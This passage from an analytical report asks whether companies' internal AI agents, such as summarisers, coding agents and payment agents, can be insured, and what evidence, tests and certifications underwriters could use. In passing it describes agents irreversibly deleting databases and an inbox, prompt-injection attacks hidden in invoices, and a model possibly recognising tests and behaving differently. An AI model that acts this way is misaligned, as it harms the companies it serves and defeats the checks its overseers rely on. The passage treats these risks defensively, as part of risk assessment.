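| Criterion | Read-only summariser | Coding agent with live access | Payment agent | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random losses | Mostly | Doubtful: one bad instruction can set off many actions | Mostly, though one error can repeat | Test results; a clause that treats repeated errors as one loss |
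| Maximum possible loss | Depends on the decisions it informs | Possibly the whole business | The money it can send before someone stops it | Limit |
| Average loss | Probably moderate | Unclear: trivial faults and disasters | Moderate | Deductible and limit |
| Loss frequency | Many errors, few recognised losses | Severe losses rare at any one company | Errors per payment can be counted | The company's own error records |
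| Information asymmetry | Do staff check the summaries? | What can it delete, and are the backups safe? | Do the caps and approvals work? | Evidence from inside the company |
| Affordable premium | Perhaps too small to repay an inspection | Probably high | Can rise and fall with payments | Deductible; better evidence |
| Cover limits | Usually adequate | Perhaps too low for a large company | Usually adequate | Controls that shrink the worst loss |
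| Public policy and legal limits | No special obstacle | No special obstacle | No special obstacle | Exclude deliberate harm and any fines the law bars from cover |

The summariser comes closest to meeting all nine conditions, but it may be too small a risk to insure separately. If its expected loss is $2,000 a year and an inspection costs $10,000, no carrier can sell a separate policy at a sensible price. The company would do better to keep the summariser within its professional liability cover, if its carrier has not excluded AI. In the worst case, a missed clause can still cost as much as the contract is worth.

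The coding agent is the hardest of the three to insure. PocketOS lost its production databases and their backups in nine seconds. A carrier can protect itself with a $5 million limit, but a company that could lose $80 million would still bear the other $75 million. The limit therefore meets the second criterion at the expense of the seventh. Backups that the agent can't reach would help both the carrier and the company by reducing the loss, but the carrier can't see from outside whether they exist. The agent's task is also hard to define in a contract because it changes every day.

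One advantage of the payment agent is that its losses are sums of money. At 800 payments a day, each capped at $20,000, it could still in theory send out $16 million in a day. If the company also limits payments to new or recently changed bank accounts to $100,000 a day, and a clerk reviews those payments every evening, a fraudster who supplies false bank details can take about $100,000 before the clerk can notice. Duplicate payments to genuine suppliers could add up to more, but the company can usually ask for that money back. In the opaque version, the maximum loss is whatever the agent can reach, and the carrier may not know how much that is.

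Contract terms differ in how much the carrier has to know about the agent to use them. Limits and deductibles work even if the carrier knows nothing about it. A deductible makes the company pay for routine errors and saves the cost of handling small claims. But unless the policy requires the company to report those errors, the carrier no longer hears about them and learns less about how often the agent fails.

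An insurer can make the risk much easier to price by limiting cover to a defined task, such as making payments of up to $20,000 to existing suppliers against approved invoices. But after a loss, someone has to establish whether the agent was doing that task, and neither side can prove it without a complete trace of the agent's actions. If the trace is incomplete, the limit only postpones the information problem from the sale of the policy to the claim.

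CSIS considers information asymmetry the most fundamental failure, because fixing it makes the others easier to fix. The three deployments support this view, since almost every useful control in them is invisible from outside. Insurers also gather little information themselves. CSIS quotes a mid-2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's market, which found that "little data on AI usage is currently collected during underwriting". Internal systems make the problem worse because they leave so little public evidence.

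### Why loss data age quickly

Better information about today's agent may still not be enough. An actuarial table records how often insured events happened in the past and what they cost, so it is useful only if the future resembles the past. Old fire claims are still informative because houses burn down for much the same reasons as they did ten years ago, but AI agents change much faster.

One measure of AI capability is the length of task that an agent can complete without human intervention, which Trout and colleagues report is doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow about eightfold over a one-year policy and about five-hundredfold over three years, a period for which an actuary might normally want claims data.

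The length of task an agent can complete measures its ability, not the losses it causes. A more capable agent may well misread fewer invoices, but its owner may also stop checking its work or let it negotiate with suppliers as well as pay them, so the loss rate could rise or fall. By the time a carrier has settled the claims from one year's agents, many companies will be running different agents on different tasks. New kinds of insurance ordinarily lack data, and the problem normally eases with time, but here the old data become less useful as new data arrive.

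Trout and colleagues also conclude that actuarial models will always lag behind, because new uses and new vulnerabilities appear about as fast as capabilities grow. Reliability is improving more slowly than capability, and the worst incidents have become more serious, from an invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. Trout and colleagues also expect any insurer's private claims data to lose its value quickly. That weakens a usual reason for entering a new market early, which is to learn about the risk before competitors do.

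The opacity of AI systems further strengthens the case against insurability. Jia and colleagues write that the process behind a generative model's output is often difficult or impossible to understand. In the same report, Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine adds that general-purpose models respond to such a wide range of requests that nobody can easily foresee every incident. An agent might pay a million invoices correctly, then fail on the first one with an unusual layout and on every similar invoice after that. Its clean record would not have revealed the flaw. If failures come from hidden flaws like this, they are not independent, and neither the first criterion nor the fourth is met.

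In the Geneva Association's report, Frank Schmid, chief technology officer of the reinsurer Gen Re, says that insurers can evaluate how well a generative AI application performs even if they don't understand its inner workings. Motor insurers likewise cover drivers without knowing what goes on in their heads. The comparison has limits, because AI systems can change faster than drivers do and many deployments can share the same model. Still, opacity alone does not make a risk uninsurable, provided that someone can test the system under realistic conditions and repeat the tests when it changes.

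A company can also slow the change by keeping the same model, instructions and permissions for the whole policy year, so that last quarter's error rate remains relevant. This works better for a payment agent than for a coding agent, which the company will want to upgrade whenever a better model appears. Attackers keep improving even when the agent stays the same.

### The case for cover in the billions

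Trout and colleagues are pessimistic about actuarial data, but they claim that carriers could offer companies AI coverage towers in the billions of dollars by 2030. A coverage tower is a stack of policies, often from several carriers, in which each policy starts to pay when a loss exceeds the limit of the one below. Even a $1 billion tower would be at least 20 times the highest limits in today's specialist market.

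Trout and colleagues argue that insurers don't have to wait for a history of claims. Cyber insurers can hire testers to break into a customer's network before they quote a price, and AI insurers could likewise test an agent on the work it will do. The results would substitute for claims data and would describe the agent the company runs now. To make this work at scale, Trout and colleagues want the industry to build eight things together: shared incident data, catastrophe models, technical standards, clear contracts, methods for selecting risks, pricing, monitoring and claims handling.

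Several measures could help internal AI risk meet Berliner's criteria for insurability. Shared incident data would help insurers estimate loss frequency and average loss, and standards and tests would narrow the information gap. For now, contracts could exclude losses that carriers cannot bear, such as those from the failure of a model that many policyholders use. Testing and data sharing both have precedents. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to address the new hazards of electricity. The Closed Claims Project later pooled medical malpractice data, and its lessons helped reduce deaths sharply while insurance became easier to buy.

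Cyber insurance also shows that carriers can sell cover for a risk that does badly on Berliner's test. *Insurability of Cyber Risk* (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015) examined 994 cyber losses and found highly interrelated losses, a lack of data and severe information asymmetries. Cyber insurance grew despite these problems, and critics now raise much the same ones about AI. However, cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature, according to CSIS, and the 2030 target gives AI insurance about four years.

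The target also depends on competitors cooperating. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that many of the plan's eight parts are useful only once others exist, and that some would benefit every insurer, including those that paid nothing towards them. Each insurer therefore has a reason to wait for the others to act. The lead author's employer sells AI insurance and would gain if the industry adopted the plan. Cover in the billions by 2030 is possible, but looks optimistic.

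Most internal deployments need much less than that. The company with the controlled payment agent might want $1 million of cover, far below the limits specialist carriers already offer. Towers in the billions matter more to developers of widely used models and to very large companies whose agents could stop the whole business.

### AI or the deployment

For a single policy, insurability depends mainly on how the AI system is deployed. The same model could power all three systems in the table, yet the summariser meets most of the criteria and the coding agent meets few. Caps, approvals and safe backups change the maximum loss even when the model stays the same. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) likewise estimates losses from an agent's observed behaviour, its setting and how much its customer stands to lose.

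Two difficulties apply to AI in general. AI changes rapidly, so any evidence about its risks soon goes out of date, however good the company's controls are. A carrier could also insure 10,000 well-run payment agents and still have a dangerous portfolio if they all depend on one model, even though each company might be worth insuring on its own.

A carrier could insure even an opaque, high-autonomy agent, but with a low limit, a large deductible and a high premium. Biener and Eling explain that a premium includes a loading, or extra charge, for uncertainty in the carrier's estimate of losses. For an opaque agent, that loading could exceed the expected loss. If the agent is in fact very reliable, its owner would be paying mostly for the carrier's uncertainty, and would have good reason either to produce better evidence or to go without insurance.

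## What an underwriter needs to see inside the organisation

Almost all the evidence that would reduce an insurer's uncertainty is inside the company. Cyber underwriters can partly get around this problem because firms such as BitSight and SecurityScorecard score companies from outside, using signs like open network ports, security certificates and malware infections. Trout and colleagues note that automated scans now assess an applicant's security in minutes, which has helped insurers cover more small and medium-sized businesses.

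The same scan would find almost nothing about an internal payment agent. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, the consultant Joerg Proeve explains that a public chatbot might show how well it resists prompt injection, but would not show an agent's authority, data flows or approval thresholds, or what happens after the agent makes a wrong decision.

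Asking the company is not enough either. Proeve, a former chief operating officer of a cyber managing general agent, recalls that cyber insurers used to ask applicants whether they had multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Applicants ticked "yes", but he roughly estimates that half had not set it up properly. Insurers began to check independently only after a wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021.

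### The evidence, item by item

Evidence about an agent can help a carrier estimate how often losses will happen (frequency) or how large they could be (severity). After a loss, it can also help establish what happened (proof). The items below come mainly from lists by Trout and colleagues and by Zhu.

| Evidence | Bears on | Who holds it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of AI systems | Frequency | IT, purchasing | Omits tools that staff adopted without approval |
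| Task and users | Frequency | The department using the agent | Describes the original task, not the current one |
| Model and version | Frequency, proof | IT, model vendor | The vendor may update a model without changing its name |
| Permissions | Severity | IT security | Shows what the company intended, not what the agent's credentials allow |
| Reversibility of actions | Severity | IT, finance, the bank | Assumes that backups work |
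| Spending caps | Severity | Finance, the bank | Limits each payment but not the daily total |
| Human approval points | Frequency, severity | The department using the agent | People may approve without looking |
| Logs | Proof | IT, agent vendor | May record the agent's own account instead of its actions |
| Change records | Frequency, proof | IT | May omit changes to the agent's instructions |
| Incidents and near misses | Frequency | Risk manager | An empty record may mean that nobody counts |
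| Shutdown and rollback | Severity | IT | Nobody may have tried the plan |
| Person responsible | Frequency, severity | Senior management | The person may have a title but no power to stop the agent |

An agent's permissions matter most for the severity of a loss, and a company can easily misdescribe them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide from a company that sells agents, warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions the company has authorised. PocketOS lost its databases to an agent with a valid credential. An underwriter should ask for the access settings themselves, exported from the payment system and the bank, and compare them with the agent's task.

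An underwriter also needs to know where the company enforces a spending cap. If the cap exists only in the agent's written instructions, the agent may misread it, or an attacker may persuade the agent to ignore it. If the bank's software rejects any payment above $20,000, the cap holds whatever the agent does.

Whether an action can be reversed depends on the surrounding systems as well as on the action itself. Li describes how OpenClaw, an open-source agent, irreversibly deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory. With a separate copy of the mail, the same mistake would have been a nuisance. According to Insurance Business' *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance*, specialists consider the ability to restore systems and data quickly a critical influence on the size of a loss. The best evidence of this ability is a dated record of the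 company restoring its data.

Model versions and change records show whether past results still apply. A change in permissions can matter as much as a new model. Zhu argues that giving an agent more autonomy can change the risk more than revenue growth does.

Incident records are easy to misread because careful companies find more errors. An underwriter can use a record of 40 wrong payments caught before they left the bank, but a report of no errors may mean that the company has an excellent agent or that it has no system for noticing mistakes.

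Trout and colleagues consider facts about the people in charge some of the most useful evidence an underwriter can gather. They suggest asking who manages AI risk, what powers and track record that person has, and whether they can explain basic safeguards. An interview takes little effort, but a well-briefed manager can explain a safeguard that the company has never applied.

### The rule of two

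One safeguard that Trout and colleagues would expect such a manager to know is the "rule of two". Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes that, within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs, such as emails from strangers.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

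Under Meta's rule, if a task needs all three properties, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent. The rule builds on the "lethal trifecta" but is stricter. An agent that can't contact anyone outside the company avoids the trifecta, but it may still be able to change a supplier's bank details, which counts as the third property under Meta's rule.

The rule limits severity because a serious prompt injection attack needs all three properties. The attacker's text has to reach the agent, the agent has to reach something valuable, and it then has to act. If any of these steps is missing, the attack cannot do its worst damage, even if the agent obeys the hidden instruction. The rule does not depend on the agent recognising an attack, which is a strength because Meta describes prompt injection as an unsolved weakness of all large language models. The rule may not make attacks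 less frequent, but it reduces the largest possible loss.

The payment agent has all three properties, but the company could split the job. One agent would read each invoice and pass on only the supplier number, invoice number and amount. Ordinary software would match these to an approved order and pay the account already on file, and a person would confirm any change of bank details. Text hidden in an invoice might still change the amount paid, but it could not redirect the payment to a new account.

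Meta says the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. One of its examples is an internal coding agent that can change production systems but reads only trusted data. That agent complies with the rule, and the agent at PocketOS, where no outsider was involved, might comply too. To assess the risk of ordinary mistakes, an underwriter still has to look at caps, backups and approvals.

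### Measuring human oversight

An underwriter needs to see what human reviewers do, because many companies will say that a human is "in the loop" and an underwriter can learn very little from that claim alone. The basic measure is the override rate, the share of the agent's proposed actions that reviewers reject or change.

Suppose the company requires a second approval for payments above $5,000, and the agent makes 40 of these a day, or 10,000 in a year of 250 working days. Reviewers reject 20 of the 10,000, an override rate of 0.2%. If they rarely reject a correct payment, the override rate is roughly the agent's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers catch. A company whose agent makes few errors and whose reviewers catch most of them could therefore report the same override rate as one whose agent makes many errors and whose reviewers miss most of them.

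| | Good agent, careful reviewers | Poor agent, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments proposed | 20 | 200 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 100% | 10% |
| Override rate | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Wrong payments sent | 0 | 180 |

To tell these companies apart, the underwriter needs a separate estimate of how many errors the reviewers catch. The company could plant 50 false payments among the real ones. If reviewers stop 45, they catch about 90% of errors, so the 20 real rejections imply about 22 wrong payments, about two of which went out. If they stop only five, the same 20 rejections imply about 200 wrong payments. The estimate is rough, because 50 is a small sample and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

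Review times are easier to collect, since approval software usually records them. A reviewer who clears 40 payments in four minutes spends an average of six seconds on each, which is too little time to compare an invoice with an order. Long review times prove less, because the reviewer may have left the screen open while doing something else, so it also helps to know whether the reviewer opened the invoice.

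A high override rate is also ambiguous. The agent may be performing poorly, or reviewers may be rejecting harmless differences in how it labels payments. The company should therefore record the reason for each rejection. Trout and colleagues list override rates and whether corrections are accepted as evidence, but give no threshold for a good result. A sensible threshold would depend on the task.

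Oversight can also weaken during the policy year, as Anthropic's data on experienced users suggested. In November 2026 the broker Lockton warned that human safeguards are becoming less effective as agents make transactions autonomously, and that this could change underwriting and pricing (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*).

### A scale of delegated authority

An underwriter who compares many applicants needs a short way to record how much power each agent has. Zhu describes five levels of autonomy and delegated authority:

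1. Assistive systems produce text or code but cannot act on it.
2. Tool-enabled copilots retrieve information and prepare actions, but a person approves the important ones.
3. Autonomous digital agents carry out transactions, change files or contact outsiders themselves.
4. Multi-agent systems divide work among several agents.
5. Cyber-physical agents control equipment such as robots or vehicles.

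Zhu calls autonomy a "first-order rating variable", meaning it should directly affect the price, because it influences the frequency and severity of claims. But the five autonomy levels do not always rank risk correctly. A group of agents that work together to summarise documents is at level 4, yet it can do less harm than a single level 3 agent with access to the company's bank account. Level 3 is also too broad, since it includes both the controlled and the opaque payment agent.

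For pricing, an underwriter could keep Zhu's first two levels, split the third, and record separately whether the agent directs other agents or controls equipment.

| Grade | Authority | Example | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Advises | Produces information only | Lists suspicious invoices | Access settings that show no power to make changes |
| 2. Prepares | A person approves each important action | Fills in payments for a clerk to release | Approval log with review times and overrides |
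| 3. Acts within limits | Acts alone, but other software enforces limits | Pays existing suppliers up to $5,000 | The bank's settings and a record of a blocked payment |
| 4. Acts without firm limits | Can take large or irreversible actions alone | Can pay any amount to any account | Complete traces and a tested shutdown |

The grade should reflect the most powerful action the agent's credentials allow. An agent that has only paid small invoices but could empty the account belongs in grade 4. So does an agent whose owner cannot prove that its limits exist, which gives the owner a reason to find the proof.

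One agent may also need separate grades for different powers, because it might only prepare payments but send emails without approval. Zhu lists the powers that matter most for pricing: moving money, contacting outsiders, changing live systems, making consequential decisions, handling regulated or sensitive data, and controlling physical processes. The grades rank agents by authority, but they do not show how much more a grade 4 agent should cost to insure than a grade 3 agent.

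### What carriers ask now

Insurers currently ask for much less than this on application forms. In December 2025, IT Brew described due diligence for AI underwriting as "still emerging". Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications* gives the example of Philadelphia Indemnity, which asks applicants what percentage of their revenue they earn from AI software or services. A manufacturer could truthfully answer zero even if an AI agent pays all its suppliers.

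*AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a law firm's presentation to the Lloyd's market, suggests better questions. Underwriters would ask who checks the AI's output, what qualifications the checkers have and how the company trains users. They would also ask whether clients have consented to the use of their confidential data, whether the system is open or ring-fenced, how contracts divide liability, and what protects the system from cyberattack. These questions are suited to insuring an accountant or lawyer who passes AI output to clients. They don't cover what the system can do on its own, so they deal mainly with what Zhu calls information risk and leave out most action risk.

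In Andrews's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, Panos Leledakis, who runs a training academy for financial advisers, says insurers are considering usage policies, access controls and staff training. He also sees growing interest in human review of client communications and in logs of AI output, but could not confirm that AI governance was yet a standard or decisive underwriting criterion. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* advises buyers to document who owns and governs their AI before renewing a policy, and to examine their vendors more closely.

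Beazley's *Spotlight on Cyber Threats and Tech Advances 2026* (2026) describes a "governance gap" in which ungoverned AI exposes sensitive data and flawed decisions go unchecked. These concerns also apply to internal agents, so an underwriter can ask the applicant who oversees the system, what sensitive data it can reach, and who checks its decisions before they take effect.

CyberCube, a cyber risk analytics firm, has the questions closest to the evidence list. Insurance Business reports that CyberCube says insurers are watching three areas: whether agents have only the access they need, whether safeguards apply before high-impact actions such as deleting data, and whether the company can detect abnormal behaviour. An underwriter who asked these questions, and asked for documents as well as answers, would be able to tell the two payment agents apart. Proeve says most AI underwriting still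 relies on governance, such as approval processes and human oversight, and doubts that this is enough.

### What underwriters believe about their clients

Underwriters are more confident in their clients' AI risk management than the evidence justifies. In the Lloyd's Market Association's mid-2025 survey, 45% of responses rated it adequate in most cases, 37% rated it adequate to prevent a severe loss, and only 18% rated it inadequate.

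Companies' own answers are less reassuring. In a Deloitte survey (2026), only 21% reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents, while 74% planned to deploy agentic AI within two years. The survey covered 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries, according to GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Finds Enterprises Charging Ahead With AI Agents*. Trout and colleagues compare the two surveys and see a "significant disconnect".

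The comparison is suggestive but loose, because the Lloyd's survey covered AI in general, including self-driving cars, while Deloitte asked about autonomous agents. "Adequate" is also a lower standard than "mature", and a company that hasn't yet deployed agents has little reason to have mature governance for them. Deloitte also sells advice on AI governance. But executives tend to overrate their own readiness, so even 21% may be too high. In Beazley's survey of 3,500 business leaders, 82% felt prepared for cyber risk, which the insurer considers overconfident.

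The Lloyd's survey itself gives a better reason for doubt. For the scenario in which AI gives a client bad advice, 89% of respondents called risk management adequate, but 33% did not know whether clients tested their systems adequately. If the same people answered both questions, at least 22% called risk management adequate without knowing whether the testing was. No more than 19 people answered for this scenario, so the percentages are imprecise. The Lloyd's Market Association acknowledges that respondents relied mostly on opinion, because insurers are remote from their clients' use of AI.

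### Two evidence files for the invoice agent

The two versions of the payment agent show what an underwriter would learn from a full evidence file. In this invented example, each company makes 200,000 payments a year.

| Evidence | Controlled agent | Opaque agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | All AI tools, checked against purchasing records | The payment agent only |
| Task and users | Pays approved invoices; six named staff can instruct it | "Supports the finance team" |
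| Model and version | Fixed version, with the date of the last change | Whatever the vendor currently supplies |
| Permissions | Exported settings; cannot edit bank details | Uses a finance administrator's login |
| Reversibility | Record of past recalls and recoveries | "The bank can reverse errors" |
| Spending caps | Bank enforces $20,000 per payment and $100,000 a day to new or changed accounts | $20,000 limit in the agent's instructions |
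| Human approval | 10,000 reviews above $5,000; 20 rejections; median of 2.5 minutes; reviewers caught 45 of 50 planted errors | "Staff monitor the agent" |
| Logs | Complete traces, stored where the agent cannot alter them | Payments, but not the documents or instructions behind them |
| Change records | Every change to model, instructions and permissions | None |
| Incidents and near misses | 20 wrong payments stopped; 31 smaller ones sent, 29 of them recovered | "No incidents" |
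| Shutdown and rollback | Staff stopped the agent in four minutes during a drill | "Contact the vendor" |
| Person responsible | Head of payments, who can stop the agent | "IT department" |
| Authority grade | 3 | 4 |

The opaque company might look like the better risk on a yes-or-no form, because both companies could tick "yes" for a spending cap, human oversight and logs, but only the controlled company would have to report incidents. The controlled company would look better if the insurer asked for numbers and documents instead.

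The reviewers' results at the controlled company imply about 22 wrong payments among the 10,000 large ones. At the same error rate, the other 190,000 would include about 420 wrong payments, but the company found only 31. Large invoices may be harder to process, or the company may be missing most of the errors in its small payments. The underwriter could ask it to recheck a random sample of 2,000 small payments, which would contain about four errors at the higher rate and probably none at the lower one.

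For the opaque company, the underwriter cannot estimate the error rate or the largest possible loss. The company could fix some of this within days by giving the agent its own login and asking the bank to enforce the cap. But it cannot recreate the records it failed to keep last year, so an insurer that wanted to cover it now would have to rely more on tests of the agent.

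## Tests, audits and certificates as pricing evidence

A tester could run the opaque company's payment agent on several thousand invoices within a month and count the mistakes. An agent installed only weeks ago has little history, so a test may be the best evidence available. How much an insurer can learn from the result depends on the kind of test, the number of trials and who ran it.

### Four kinds of test

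Trout and colleagues distinguish four kinds of test. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that gives comparable scores across models. A performance evaluation runs one system on the work its owner will give it. Red teaming is an attempt to make the system misbehave, for example by hiding instructions in an invoice. Chaos testing, also called fault injection, breaks part of a system to see whether the damage spreads.

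Performance evaluations help a carrier mainly to estimate loss frequency. A tester would give the payment agent real invoices with known correct answers, run it in a copy of the payment system, and count wrong amounts, wrong accounts and duplicate payments. Six mistakes in 3,000 invoices would suggest an error rate of 0.2%, or about 400 wrong payments a year. A carrier cannot make this calculation from a benchmark score, because the benchmark's tasks differ from the company's. Trout and colleagues call benchmarks "blunt instruments", useful for a first sorting of applicants but less useful for pricing a specific deployment.

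A carrier can learn more about severity from red teaming. The tester looks for the worst thing an attacker could make the agent do, which might be a single payment of $20,000 or a transfer of everything in the account. The success rate of these attacks is not a loss frequency. If 2% of invoices with hidden instructions work, the number of frauds per year still depends on how many of them criminals send, which the test cannot measure. Red teamers also need to persist, since Trout and colleagues warn that a refusal that holds on the first prompt often weakens by the tenth.

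Fault injection is most useful where several agents or programs depend on each other. Suppose an agent reads invoices and ordinary software matches them to orders. A tester could make the agent drop a decimal point, so that $1,250.00 becomes $125,000, and see whether the software stops the payment. The tester could also disconnect the approval system to check that the deployment holds every payment until the system comes back, rather than sending them all without approval.

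### How many clean trials a low failure rate takes

Suppose the payment agent makes no mistakes in a test. Its true failure rate is probably not zero, and the number of trials determines how high it could still be. If the agent fails on a fraction *p* of invoices and the trials are independent, the chance of *N* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*N*. By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*N* to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*N*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This 95% upper bound is known as the rule of three.

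| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Wrong payments a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 200 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 20 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 2 |

A clean test of 300 invoices is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. The controlled company's agent got about 0.22% of large payments wrong, and an agent with that error rate would make no mistakes on 300 invoices about half the time.

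If a wrong payment costs an average of $500 after recoveries, 2,000 of them a year cost $1 million and two cost $1,000. A carrier that had only the 300 clean trials, and charged for the highest error rate consistent with those trials, would ask for a premium that no company would pay. The real rate may be far lower than this upper bound, but the carrier would need evidence from outside the test to estimate it.

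One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*N*, so the tester would need about 470,000 trials instead of 300,000 to support a rate of 1 in 100,000.

Running that many trials may be affordable. At an assumed 10 cents per invoice, 300,000 trials would cost $30,000. Finding 300,000 invoices with correct answers is harder. The company adds 200,000 invoices a year to its archive, but if the agent made those payments itself, the test would treat any mistakes nobody caught as correct answers. Someone would have to recheck at least a sample by hand.

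No feasible test can measure the risk of the rarest and largest losses. If the agent would send a disastrous payment once in ten million attempts, even 300,000 trials would almost certainly miss it. A payment cap enforced by the bank is much better evidence and is easier to test. Ordinary software follows the same rule every time, so if the bank rejects a payment of $20,001, an insurer can be fairly sure that it will reject the next one too.

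### How a clean test can mislead

The rule of three assumes that the test invoices are a random sample of the real ones. If 1% of the company's invoices are handwritten and the test includes none, even 300,000 trials without an error don't show how the system handles the 2,000 handwritten invoices the company pays each year. A carrier can reduce this problem by drawing a random sample from the company's archive instead of letting the company choose the invoices, but the archive won't include invoices from next year's new suppliers.

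The trials must also be independent. Suppose a tester writes 300 invoice templates and produces 1,000 versions of each by changing the names and amounts. If the agent's failures depend on the layout and not on the names or amounts, this is closer to a test of 300 invoices than of 300,000, and the upper bound on its failure rate is nearer to 1 in 100. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, describes a library of more than 5,000 attack scenarios in *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), but adds that many are variations within a category and not separate techniques. Even 5,000 passes would not support an upper bound of 3 in 5,000, because an attacker looks for a method that works instead of picking one at random.

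A test result also applies only to the system as it was on the day of the test. *Response to Consultation*, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, lists changes that should lead to a new assessment, including changes to the model, its instructions, its tools, its permissions and the thresholds for human approval. AIUC generally prefers to retest only the affected parts, provided the owner can show that the rest is unaffected. This is easy to show if the bank lowers a cap but hard if the company installs a new model, because every decision the agent makes goes through the model. After a model change, the count of clean trials arguably goes back to zero.

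Finally, a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. An AI model could learn to do something similar in training without anyone intending it. A payment agent might recognise a test from invented supplier names or an account in which no money ever moves. Reading the model's displayed reasoning would not settle whether this had happened, since AIUC points out that such reasoning may not reflect the steps a model actually took. A better check would be to compare the error rate in the test with the rate among real payments that staff recheck afterwards.

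### Whether tests can replace loss records

The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re published a report called *Anthropic's Fourth Way* in June 2026. Its main complaint is that current evaluations were not developed for underwriting and put measured performance ahead of behaviour in real conditions, according to Mixides (2026), in *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*. Ed Pocock, the broker's global head of cyber security, says insurers need to know how models fail, how often, and whether many policyholders' systems could fail together (Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*).

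Several popular benchmarks have also become too easy to help insurers tell applicants apart. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) gives two of the report's examples, scores of about 95% on a test of advanced science and about 98% on a programming test. Developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable. A model with a high score can still misread instructions or decide inconsistently, which is how a payment agent would cause a claim.

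Gallagher Re also argues that restricting access to AI models could make their risks harder to price. Anthropic released its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to a vetted group of partners. If that practice spreads and independent evaluators cannot test such models, Gallagher Re argues, insurers will be pricing uncertainty instead of risk, and buyers will face higher premiums, narrower cover or both. Pocock told Rosanes that a model nobody can evaluate independently "cannot be meaningfully priced".

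Insurers can probably still get independent tests of an internal deployment when access to the underlying model is restricted. Restricted access limited who could evaluate Mythos, but the UK's AI Security Institute did test it. A company that runs a restricted model inside its own payment system can usually let a tester try the finished agent. The insurer needs to know how often that agent misdirects money more than it needs to know everything else the model can do.

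Trout and colleagues argue that tests can substitute for loss records, because a loss table averages over an industry, while two systems built on the same model can fail at very different rates depending on their safeguards, instructions and setting. A performance evaluation measures the system the insurer is about to cover, as it runs now. They cite nuclear power as a precedent. By the 1970s insurers were rating nuclear incidents with remarkable accuracy despite very little data, which Trout and colleagues attribute partly to on-site inspections and specialist engineers. But nuclear plants change much more slowly than AI agents, and insurers have only a few hundred plants to inspect.

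Gallagher Re mainly criticises benchmarks, and Trout and colleagues don't defend them as a basis for price either. Gallagher Re wants tests with realistic inputs, hostile conditions and repetition as models change, and Trout and colleagues recommend nearly the same thing. They differ mostly in how soon they expect insurers to have such tests. Cost is probably not the main obstacle to such testing. According to Risk & Insurance, one broad set of benchmarks cost just under $5,000 to run on a leading model, although a test built around one company's invoices would need more preparation.

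Tests can replace part of a loss table by giving a usable error rate for common mistakes, provided someone runs thousands of representative trials. They do not show what each mistake will cost, so insurers have to estimate that from the company's recoveries or from similar human errors.

### What AIUC-1 requires

Most carriers will not design their own tests, so they may look for a certificate instead. In 2025, AIUC launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. The July 2026 release, which AIUC attached to its submission, has 51 active requirements in six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society.

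Six of the requirements call for testing at least once every three months. The tests cover attacks, harmful outputs, outputs outside the agent's purpose, hallucinations, tool calls, and any other risks the customer defines. The tool-call test matters most for a payment agent. In it, the tester tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted information or make decisions beyond its intended scope. Under a related requirement, companies should restrict the agent to approved functions, set transaction caps and log every tool call.

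Two details of AIUC-1 would matter to an underwriter. First, it makes human approval of sensitive actions optional, so a certified agent could pay invoices with nobody checking them. Second, its tool-call test concentrates on actions beyond the agent's authority, but many payment errors involve actions the agent is authorised to take. For example, an agent that pays a genuine invoice twice has used an approved tool for an approved purpose. The test for customer-defined risks could cover duplicate payments, but only if someone thinks to include them.

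The requirements specify how often to test but not a maximum failure rate. Trout and colleagues say that certification does depend on reaching set scores, but a certificate shows only that the agent passed. To estimate a loss rate, an underwriter needs the number of trials, the number of failures and a description of each failure.

According to AIUC's submission, external auditors accredited by AIUC assess the company's controls, while AIUC runs the recurring technical tests, then reviews the material and issues the certificate. Sensiba, a firm that sells these audits, says the auditor has to examine production code, configuration and logs. These reveal considerably more than an application form would, and the opaque company lacks some of them.

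The main weakness of certificates for internal deployments is their scope. Vendors that sell agents will hold many of the certificates, and a company that buys a certified agent can still give it a finance administrator's login. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, adds in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data the audit covers. Zeltser advises buyers to check the model versions and data flows, and to ask for the latest quarterly test. AIUC itself says that a provider's certificate does not show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled.

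### AIUC-1, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

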